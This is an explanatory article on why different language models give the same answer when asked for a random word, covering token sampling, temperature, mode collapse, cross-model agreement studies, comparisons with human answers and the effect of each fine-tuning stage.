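# Why different language models give the same "random" word: convergence, mode collapse and tournament sampling

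## How does a language model pick a word?

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models from more than twenty laboratories to "Pick a word". They answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

When different language models are asked for a random word, their answers cluster, even though any English word would do and the models come largely from competing companies that train them separately. The reasons lie in how a model turns a request into a reply and in how developers trained it beforehand.

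### From the request to the reply

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Strictly, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are a single token, while rarer ones are usually split into several. The probabilities over all possible next tokens are called the next-token distribution.

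Suppose a user types "Pick a word. Reply with one word only." The software first assembles the full text, which usually begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction from the provider that the user does not see. It cuts this text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers for the neural network. The network runs once over the whole sequence and produces a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A separate routine then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the routine selects a special token that marks the end of the reply.

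So the model picks one token at a time, rather than a whole word. If "serendipity" takes several tokens, its probability as an answer is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on, times the probability of stopping after the last. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used this product to compute how likely a model is to answer with each integer when asked for a random one. Without the stopping factor, the figure for "1" could include some of the probability of "17", which may begin with the same token. Ansari also had to add the probabilities of two spellings of every number, since "17" with a leading space and "17" without one are different tokens in most systems.

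Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, so the same model gives the same reply to the same text. Jurafsky and Martin note that this produces generic and repetitive writing, and that most systems sample instead. Ordinary sampling introduces chance by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and selecting the token whose share of the probability it falls in. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a number below 0.5 gives the first, a number between 0.5 and 0.8 the second, and anything higher the third.

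Temperature is a setting that changes the odds before the draw. The software divides every logit by the temperature *T* and only then applies softmax:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T)

where u(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the words "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four tokens whose logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The last column below adds the entropy of each distribution.

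| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.0 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is and is calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is zero when one token is certain, one bit for a fair coin, and two bits for four equally likely tokens. A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but no temperature changes the order of the tokens, so "all" is the most likely in every row. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which is what a request for temperature 0 is meant to produce. Providers do not always apply the setting, and 47 of the 105 connections that Parikh tested ignored it.

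### What the word "random" does

The sampling routine uses a random number generator to draw each token, and it works the same way whether the user asks for a random word or for the capital of France. The network processes the word "random" like any other text, so the word can change the next-token distribution but not how the routine draws from it.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) write in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that sampling happens outside the model, so a model can follow an instruction to be random only if the network puts the right odds into its token probabilities. They told three recent Gemini models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times in separate calls. Each server should have received about a quarter of the inspections, but the least-inspected server got about 3% with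 one model and 0.1% with the other two.

An instruction can move the peak of a distribution without flattening it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a uniformly random integer, 200 times for each range, at temperature 1. Between 1 and 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls. Between 1 and 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52%. They also asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The model answered A every time, and when the odds were swapped, it answered B every time. It could still describe the 70/30 distribution correctly when asked to do so in a single call. A correct description only requires the right text, but the model's answers can follow those odds only if its next-token distribution matches them. Jang and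 colleagues conclude that the failure occurs before sampling.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Gu and colleagues point out that this reasoning may already have fixed a particular value, so sampling the final answer can change little. In that case, any randomness comes mainly from sampling the earlier tokens.

A model can sometimes get randomness from outside. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) describes the usual practice where statistics matter, in which a model with access to tools writes Python code that calls an external random number library. Strong models can also do quite well with a random seed that someone else supplies in the prompt, according to Gu and colleagues. When a model is asked to pick a word without a tool or a seed, the only randomness comes from the sampling routine, which can vary the answer only as far as the distribution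 allows.

### How an assistant gets its distribution

The distribution comes from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model replied with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on example instructions and answers, scoring its predictions only on the answer tokens. Next, preference tuning uses pairs of responses in which people or another model have marked one as better, and raises the probability of the better one. It does this either by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which typically trains a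 separate reward model to score responses, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs directly. The last stage rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. All four stages adjust the same network, so any of them can shift the probabilities that follow "Pick a word", even if its data never contain that request.

### Repeating oneself and agreeing with others

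A 46% share could arise in very different ways. About 48 of the 105 models might answer "serendipity" every time and the rest never, or every model might give it in a little under half of its replies. Telling such cases apart requires measuring both within-model repetition and between-model agreement, which *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes as intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity. The first means that one model gives the same answer when asked again in a fresh conversation, and the second means that different models give the same answer to the same prompt.

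Each draw needs a new conversation to be independent of the others. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023), an early test of language models as samplers, distinguishes between repeated independent draws and a list that the model writes in one reply, where every item depends on the items before it. A model that writes ten different words in a list may still give the same first word in every new conversation.

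Both quantities have a simple measure, the collision probability: the chance that two draws give the same answer. Take a model that answers "serendipity" with probability 0.5, "ephemeral" with 0.3 and "lantern" with 0.2. Two separate conversations both yield "serendipity" with probability 0.5 × 0.5, and likewise for the other words, so the chance of a match is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

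or 38%. For two models, the sum of p² becomes the sum of p × q, where p is the first model's probability for a word and q the second's.

Now suppose the first model has a stronger favourite, with a probability of 0.9 on "serendipity" and 0.05 on each of the other two words, while a second model puts 0.9 on "lantern" and 0.05 on each of the others. Each model repeats itself in about 82% of pairs of conversations (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025), but the two models give the same word in only about 9% (0.045 + 0.0025 + 0.045). If the second model's favourite were also "serendipity", the two would match in about 82% of pairs, though neither would repeat itself more often than before.

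By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rate at which two models agree is at most the square root of the product of their repetition rates. Two models that agree 80% of the time must therefore each repeat themselves at least 64% of the time. But repetition doesn't guarantee agreement, since two models that never vary may each always give a different word from the other. Whatever narrows a model to one answer therefore explains only part of the agreement, because something must also lead separate models to the same word.

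When choosing random numbers, a model can repeat itself almost every time and still rarely match another model. Ansari asked for an integer between 1 and 30 and fixed the opening of the reply as "Answer: ". The tuned version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 0.9996, while Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B gave 15 a probability of 0.993. Based on the published probabilities, the two would match less than once in a thousand tries. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B leaned towards 14. These are the models' exact probabilities at temperature 1, before any truncation by the sampler, so the differences are not due to chance in sampling.

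Single words also make agreement easy to score, since two answers either match or don't. For longer replies, researchers usually convert each text into a vector and measure how close the vectors are, which is less clear-cut. Answers to the same prompt already resemble each other, and Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of pairs of replies with different ideas passed the similarity threshold of 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues had used.

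### Mode collapse and its possible causes

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's output on one or a few of many valid answers. The name comes from the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. Other answers can still appear. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and a river appeared in 80.5% of them, but so did pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers in some of the others. Model collapse is a different process, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models deteriorate, losing rare content first. Mode collapse can occur in a single model that was never trained on machine-written text.

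Several things might lead separate models to favour the same word. They learn from much the same web text, and may come out of pretraining with the same preferences. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) proposes that, in random-generation tasks, supervised fine-tuning may fix a model on answers that its base version already produced under some prompts. Preference tuning may reward the typical answer over equally good unusual ones. Developers may train a model on text that other companies' models wrote, so that it learns their preferences. The provider's settings for running a model, such as temperature, may remove variety that remained after training. Watermarking might also cause repetition, at least within one model. The scheme that Anthropic announced for Claude in August 2026 hides a detectable pattern in the way the software samples tokens, as Raschka explains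 in *How Claude Watermarks AI-Generated Text* (2026).

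## How often do different models give the same answer?

Parikh's census measures how often models give the same answer to 96 short prompts. One is "Pick a word", and each of the other 95 asks for a member of a category, such as a tree, a cheese, a painter or a virtue. Every prompt ends with "Reply with one word only." Parikh sent each prompt to each of 105 models eight times, using a new conversation each time, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. Between July and early October 2026, the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to the companies hosting the models. Three models left the service partway through and have fewer answers. The census collected 78,348 usable answers.

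A script converts each answer to lower case, strips the punctuation, and merges plurals and common spelling variants. Two answers then match only if they are the same word. Exact matching avoids the difficulties of similarity scores, but requiring a single word might push models towards the same answers. Parikh checked this by repeating the prompts without that requirement and taking the first answer in each longer reply. The shares of "oak" and "apple" each changed by one percentage point, while the share of "rose" fell by eight. Answers naming people changed more. Picasso was the painter in 59% of one-word answers, but the longer replies most often named Vincent van Gogh.

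### Which answers the models share

In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer makes up at least 80% of the answers from all models combined. The models name the Sahara in 99% of their answers for deserts, quartz in 98% for minerals and Orion in 97% for constellations. Oak and hammer each make up 95% of the answers in their categories, and carrot makes up 92% for vegetables. In the median category, the most common answer makes up 58%.

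Some categories have no strong favourite. Honesty leads the virtues with 23%, and the top reptile, sound, smell and country each take between 27% and 31%. The wording of the prompt can determine whether there is a strong favourite. For "Name a gemstone", the leading answers were diamond (30%), sapphire (27%), ruby (21%) and emerald (14%), but when Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone", diamond's share was 88%.

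"Pick a word" falls between these extremes, although it allows any word in the language. The models gave 122 different words in 816 answers. "Serendipity" accounts for 372 answers (46%), far ahead of "apple" (44), "ephemeral" (30), "hello" (25) and "lantern" (24). Two answers drawn at random from the pool match about 22% of the time, and nearly all of those matches are "serendipity". For trees, the match rate is at least 90%.

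This agreement is not due to small or eccentric models. The 87 models from major US and Chinese laboratories and from companies that sell to businesses answered "serendipity" 49% of the time. The other 18, mostly small open models and models that communities tuned to have a particular persona, gave that answer 28% of the time. The two groups still have the same favourite in 82 of the 96 categories.

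Models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. Parikh took the categories where one answer had at least 75% and counted the other answers. Nikola Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Thomas Edison, and mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Broccoli made up 83% of the vegetables other than carrot, and mango 77% of the fruits other than apple. In these categories, the less common answers therefore add less variety than their number suggests. Answers to "Pick a word" other than "serendipity" vary more, with "apple" making up only about 10% of them and the rest spread across 120 words.

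### Scoring each model

Parikh scores each model by answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unlikely its answers are given what all the other models answered. For an answer *a* in one category, the surprisal in bits is

s(a) = −log₂ [(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

where n(a) is the number of times other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers from other models, and V is the number of different answers in the category, including those of the model under test. Adding 1 to the count prevents an answer that no other model gave from having infinite surprisal. The model's score is the average over all its answers in all categories.

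Suppose the other models gave 100 answers to "Name a cheese": 80 cheddar, 15 gouda and 5 brie. The model under test answers cheddar six times, gouda once and manchego once. Adding one to the count for each of the four cheeses brings the total to 104. Each cheddar scores −log₂(81/104) = 0.36 bits, the gouda scores −log₂(16/104) = 2.70 bits, and the manchego scores −log₂(1/104) = 6.70 bits. The average over the eight answers is about 1.45 bits. Each additional bit means a model's answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models.

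The scores run from 1.00 bits for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most conformist model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Claude Opus 4.7 (1.12), Gemini 3.6 Flash (1.13) and Grok 4.5 (1.17) are also near the bottom, while the community-tuned Hermes 4 70B (3.68), DeepSeek v3.2 (3.23) and Mistral Nemo (3.10) are near the top. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were unique to it, and most of those that Parikh checked by hand were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Another 27 models gave no unique answers. US frontier models and Chinese models have almost the same average scores (1.54 and 1.59).

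A model can score high by favouring unusual words or by varying its answers. To separate the two, the table also shows how often each model avoided the most common answer across all models, and how many different words it gave per prompt in eight runs.

| Model | Surprisal (bits) | Avoided the most common answer | Different words in eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 55% | 3.6 |
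| Llama 4 Scout | 2.51 | 56% | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 41% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.19 | 26% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 1.2 |

Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek v3.2 gave something other than the common answer about equally often, but Llama's alternative was nearly always the same, while DeepSeek's kept changing. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit in all eight runs. It is about as repetitive as Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company, but its answers match those of other models less often.

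Small differences in the ranking mean little because the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, but the broad order is stable. When Parikh scored each model only against models unrelated to it, the new ranking correlated at 0.993 with the original.

### Telling models apart by their favourites

Other simple questions reveal differences between models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used them to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. The questions ask for a coin flip, a favourite number or colour, or a random number, letter, word, colour, animal or city. Bruckner asked them of 165 models on OpenRouter in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times each at temperature 1. Collecting the answers cost $34.44.

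Most models repeated themselves heavily. For a typical combination of model, question and language, the most common answer made up 71% of responses and the entropy was 1 bit, compared with 6.64 bits for a uniform choice between 1 and 100. But different models favoured different answers. When asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

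Bruckner compares two models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average of their two distributions minus the average of their entropies. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For example, if one model always answers 42 and another always answers 47, the average distribution is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, and each model's own distribution has an entropy of 0, so the divergence is 1. When Bruckner split one model's answers to a question into two halves, the median divergence between the halves was 0.075, compared with 0.489 between different models.

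That gap is large enough to identify models. For each model, Bruckner found the other model with the most similar answers, and in 59.5% of cases the two belonged to the same family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. In a test of claimed identities, a threshold that wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models also wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors.

This is compatible with the agreement in the census, because a fingerprint combines many questions and can separate two models even if they differ on only some of them. Two models that always answer "oak" but never give the same number have a divergence of 0 on trees and 1 on numbers, an average of 0.5. Across all of Bruckner's questions and languages, the median distance between different models was 0.463. A typical pair could therefore agree fully on about half the questions and still be easy to tell apart, although partial overlap on every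 question could produce the same average.

Models tend to repeat their own answers whatever the prompt, but how often they agree with each other depends much more on the prompt. In the census, more than half of the models averaged fewer than two different words per prompt over eight runs. Since each model varies so little, much of the spread in categories such as virtues probably comes from differences between the models' most frequent answers. Those answers can coincide for trees and tools, which have an obvious standard example, but the numbers from 1 to 100 offer several candidates. The two studies' results may also differ partly because Bruckner switched off step-by-step reasoning, which makes answers more conventional, while Parikh left it at each model's default.

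Models with different names may not always be independent. Bruckner found a distance of 0.141 between the answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and those of an open Qwen model. The median distance between two halves of the same model's answers, over all questions, was almost the same, at 0.140. Bruckner treats this as a statistical finding and does not accuse anyone of fraud. Palmyra X5 is one of the 105 models in the census, so the census may include somewhat fewer than 105 independent models.

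### Longer answers

People rarely ask a chatbot for a single word. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, a public archive of chatbot conversations, and chose 100 of them for testing. They sampled 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models at temperature 1, and report on 25 of the models in detail.

They scored the responses by vector similarity, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies also produced the same phrases. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

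Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar independent answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. Almost any two relevant answers to the same request would be more similar than that, and the researchers now describe the comparison as a guide to the scale of the scores, not as a matched baseline.

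For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues took the original responses of 43 of the models and paired answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.72 when the ideas were sorted by grouping the vectors, and 0.70 when a language model sorted them by reading the text. The lowest averages between models that Jiang and colleagues reported are about the same, so a score of 0.71 does not show that two models' answers express the same idea.

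Some of the effect remains after this comparison. Under one sampling method, Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of responses to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, about two to three times the 20% to 32% for pairs with different ideas. Both responses in each pair came from the same model, so the 61% is better evidence of repetition within a model than of agreement between models. Schaeffer and colleagues also reproduced this repetition in a newer set of 15 models, where the average similarity within a model was 0.805.

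The count of eight models is harder to interpret. If the responses of all 25 models were thoroughly mixed, the 50 most similar would come from about 22 models, so eight lies between full separation and full mixing. Nobody has measured what count 25 independent writers would produce.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. Among responses from the 43 original models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The models therefore agreed very strongly on a single image, and Jiang and colleagues' original description of two clusters, one around rivers and the other around weavers, is wrong. Time may be a favourable example of convergence, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

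This result also lacks a human comparison. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might choose it just as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small group of online participants, but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Do people agree as much?

For one-word answers, Parikh compared the models with people using category norms that James Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004. The researchers asked US undergraduates to list members of each category and recorded how many named each item first. Twenty of the categories match ones in the census. On average, the most common answer in these categories makes up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. The models' answers are more concentrated in 18 of the 20. For example, oak makes up 95% of the models'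 answers for a tree, but only 31% of people named it first.

The models also rarely give some answers that are common among people. Fourteen percent of people named an orange as their first fruit, but only 3 of 828 model answers did. One of the two exceptions arose because 66% of the students named their own country, the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers.

Comparing eight pooled answers per model with one per person is not quite fair, so Parikh also gave each model a single vote for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories where this was possible, the top answer took 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's. The models' votes were as concentrated as an even split among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people. At least one person had also given the same answer for 92% of the models' choices, so the models mostly choose from a small subset of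 the answers people give.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The students wrote lists while each model answered a single request, so a student's first item is only roughly equivalent to a model's reply. The 20 categories also tend to have an obvious standard example. For six of them, the norms and the census used different wording, and Parikh had to use a separate run on 44 models. The students were all undergraduates in one country, but a broader group would probably give more varied answers and widen the gap.

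Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave people and models the same three tests. They recruited 114 people online, kept the answers of 102 and compared them with those of seven models from seven companies. One test asked for unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. Another, called forward flow, gave a starting word and asked for a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. The third asked for ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026).

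For each test, Wenger and Kenett calculated the average distance between different people's answers and the average distance between different models' answers. A distance of 0 means two sets of answers have the same vector.

| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Forward flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
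| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

On every test, the models' answers were more similar to one another than people's answers were. Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, scoring slightly higher on unusual uses and unrelated words and slightly lower on forward flow. A person who sees only one model's answer therefore has little reason to think it unoriginal, and can notice the similarity only by comparing several.

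The models and the people answered the same prompts, so a shared topic cannot explain the difference. A shared style could explain part of it, since the models might phrase or arrange their answers alike. For unusual uses, the gap between models and people shrinks from 0.28 to 0.14 when only one-word answers count. This suggests that phrasing contributes to the larger gap, but the models' answers are still more alike than people's. Wenger and Kenett also compared five versions of Llama with one another. The average distance between the versions' answers on unusual uses was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between unrelated models on the same objects, so by this measure models from different companies are about as similar as models from the same family.

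The human answers could have come from chatbots, a problem that Schaeffer and colleagues ran into. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspicious participants and compared the rest with answers from earlier studies, done in person before language models were widely used. The earlier answers were about as varied, and even a few undetected chatbot answers would have made the people look more alike. The seven models date from 2024 or before, so the study doesn't cover current ones.

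### Are models becoming more alike?

Parikh followed six companies' model lines (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek) across 58 releases. Later releases tend to have lower surprisal, with a rank correlation of −0.27. GPT's surprisal fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and surprisal also fell for Gemini, Grok and Qwen. Claude's fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, but rose again in several later models, reaching 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. DeepSeek's went up and down.

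These lines mix large models with small, fast ones. When Parikh compared models only within the same size class, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. The census therefore shows a decline in four of the six lines and no general trend.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* that longer answers from different models have generally become more similar. They compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing only models from different providers and from about the same time. For unusual uses of objects, the average distance between two models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that companies with many models did not drive the result, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly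 chosen model per family in each period, and the distance fell every time. They collected only one response per prompt from each model, so they could not tell whether individual models had also become more repetitive.

The answer depends on how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied 25 measures to models from five open families, with one release per family per year from 2024 to 2026. By the usual measure, which turns a whole response into one vector, the distance between models fell by 10%, consistent with Patel and colleagues' findings. But when Qiu and colleagues matched responses sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. Models also grew further apart in how common their words were and in the phrases they used to open and close a response.

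Of the 25 measures, 22 changed significantly within models, and 17 of these showed a model's own responses becoming more alike. Between models, 21 changed significantly, and 14 of these showed responses from different models becoming less alike.

Human ratings give some reason to prefer the sentence-level measure. Eight people rated how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the sentence-level measure, compared with 0.42 for the whole-response measure. Two responses on the same topic can have similar vectors while making different points, so part of the trend that Patel and colleagues found may reflect broad themes more than specific ideas. This is less of a problem for one-word answers, because the word is the whole answer. Qiu and colleagues needed at least 30 responses per prompt from every model, so they used mainly small or medium-sized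 models to limit the cost. The largest commercial models may have changed in other ways.

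## Is the favourite answer there before fine-tuning?

If similar pretraining text gives base models the same preferences, fine-tuning may only expose or strengthen them. In that case, base models should already favour the answers that assistants give, and fine-tuning should bring out a favourite even when the fine-tuning examples never mention it.

Both predictions are hard to check, because a base model that doesn't name a tree may have no favourite tree or may have continued the text differently.

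### Similarity at each stage of fine-tuning

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) began with Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, two families of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of fine-tuning. They sent each copy the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 replies per request at temperature 1, and calculated the average vector similarity between replies from the same copy.

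| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Replies are already very similar after SFT, before any preference training. Later stages make them more alike overall, but the requests that produce the most uniform replies stay largely the same, with rank correlations of 0.870 to 0.994 from one stage to the next.

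The result is clearer for OLMo than for Tülu. The smaller Tülu model's similarity of 0.706 is weak evidence of repetition, because Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same value for replies that express different ideas. Its rise of almost 0.1 during DPO is also not small. The comparison leaves out the base models, so it cannot show whether SFT created the similarity or exposed similarity that was already there.

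### Teaching a model only the form of a metaphor

To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a dataset small enough to inspect. They took 950 examples from LIMA, a collection of instructions and answers that contains no requests for metaphors, and added 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the vehicle is what the topic is compared to. The 30 metaphors avoided five topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any vehicles that might influence the model's answers on those topics. Fortier and colleagues then asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors on each of the five.

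The model still had favourites, most often calling time a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map, though its metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the most common vehicle made up 39% of the metaphors for its topic. The main experiment trained only a small set of added weights, but a repeat that adjusted all the model's weights gave similar results, with the most common vehicle's share ranging from 20% for doubt to 79% for nostalgia. The examples taught the form of a metaphor but none of these pairings, so the preferences almost certainly came from pretraining.

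The next experiment tested whether fine-tuning could also change the favourite. In separate runs, Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor per topic, using either the vehicle that had been most common, second most common or sixth most common in the first experiment, or a food that had never appeared. One example of the most common vehicle raised its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. The sixth most common reached only 1% to 12%, and the models did not adopt the foods. A model trained on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon" still called time a river in 48% of its metaphors, even after 14 passes through the training data.

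Repeating the implausible example did implant a food metaphor. For metaphors about time, the only topic tested this way, five to seven copies were enough. Those copies made up less than 1% of the training data, so the conclusion that SFT can amplify a favourite but not introduce one holds only when the example appears once. Commercial developers use far larger datasets, in which a phrase might recur many more times while making up a smaller share of the data.

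A single food example could also weaken the old favourite without replacing it. When Fortier and colleagues adjusted all the weights, the share of nostalgia metaphors that used "photograph" fell from 79% to 32%, but no metaphor used "cupcake", the example they had added.

### What base models prefer

Fortier and colleagues also got base models to converge without any fine-tuning. The models completed "Here is a metaphor about time: Time is" in many different ways, but showed clear favourites when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might.

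| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

All three base models, each trained by a different developer, favour the same vehicle for doubt and for language. This is direct evidence that models can agree before fine-tuning. However, they may already have seen chatbot text during pretraining. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more assistant-style text.

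A base model's favourite also depends on the prompt. When the text began with three well-known metaphors, 82% of the completions for time compared it to a river. With three less conventional examples, the river's share fell to 27%, and 71% of the completions compared time to something other than a river or a thief. Fine-tuning can also change the favourite. Llama's base model most often compared language to a bridge, but the version that had learned only the form of a metaphor most often compared it to a map. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing associations, and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data determine which one it uses.

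Parikh looked for the same effect in one-word answers. He gave the 96 census prompts to each published copy of three open models, 20 times per prompt, and scored the answers against those of the 105 models in the census. The table shows the average surprisal in bits and the share of answers that matched the most common answer in the census.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
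|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 (23%) | 2.44 (54%) | 2.18 (58%) | 2.15 (57%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 (25%) | 3.74 (37%) | 3.36 (43%) | 3.26 (42%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 (5%) | 5.62 (22%) | 5.75 (19%) | 5.92 (18%) |

In all three, SFT brought the answers much closer to those of other models than any later stage did. In Tülu, DPO and reinforcement learning moved them slightly further away. But some of the change during SFT comes from learning to answer the question at all, since Parikh had to sample the base models as plain text completions.

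To remove that effect, Parikh read the probabilities directly. For each category he took about six of the most common answers in the census and calculated how likely each model was to give them. The base models already ranked the census's top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT strengthened the preference, raising the top answer's share of the probability given to these candidates from 0.44 to 0.58.

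This gives limited support to the idea of shared favourites. The measure compares only answers already popular among assistants, so a base model could rank "oak" first among them and still give most of its probability to something else. In at least about a third of the categories, the base model's favourite among these answers differed from the assistants' favourite.

### What fine-tuning adds

"Serendipity" fits the pattern less well. Parikh asked each copy of OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word 200 times. The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 usable replies. After SFT it was the most common answer, with 27 of 198 replies (14%), but its share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

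The base model may still have given the word a small probability. Even at a true rate of 1.5%, the word would be absent from all 199 tries about one time in twenty. SFT would have raised that rate roughly ninefold. It could have strengthened a weak preference or taught a new one, and the word does occur in OLMo's fine-tuning data.

OLMo also does not fully represent the commercial models. Its finished version gives "serendipity" far less often than the 46% in the census, and OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 never gave it in 50 tries at any stage. Parikh therefore extends the findings to commercial models only by analogy.

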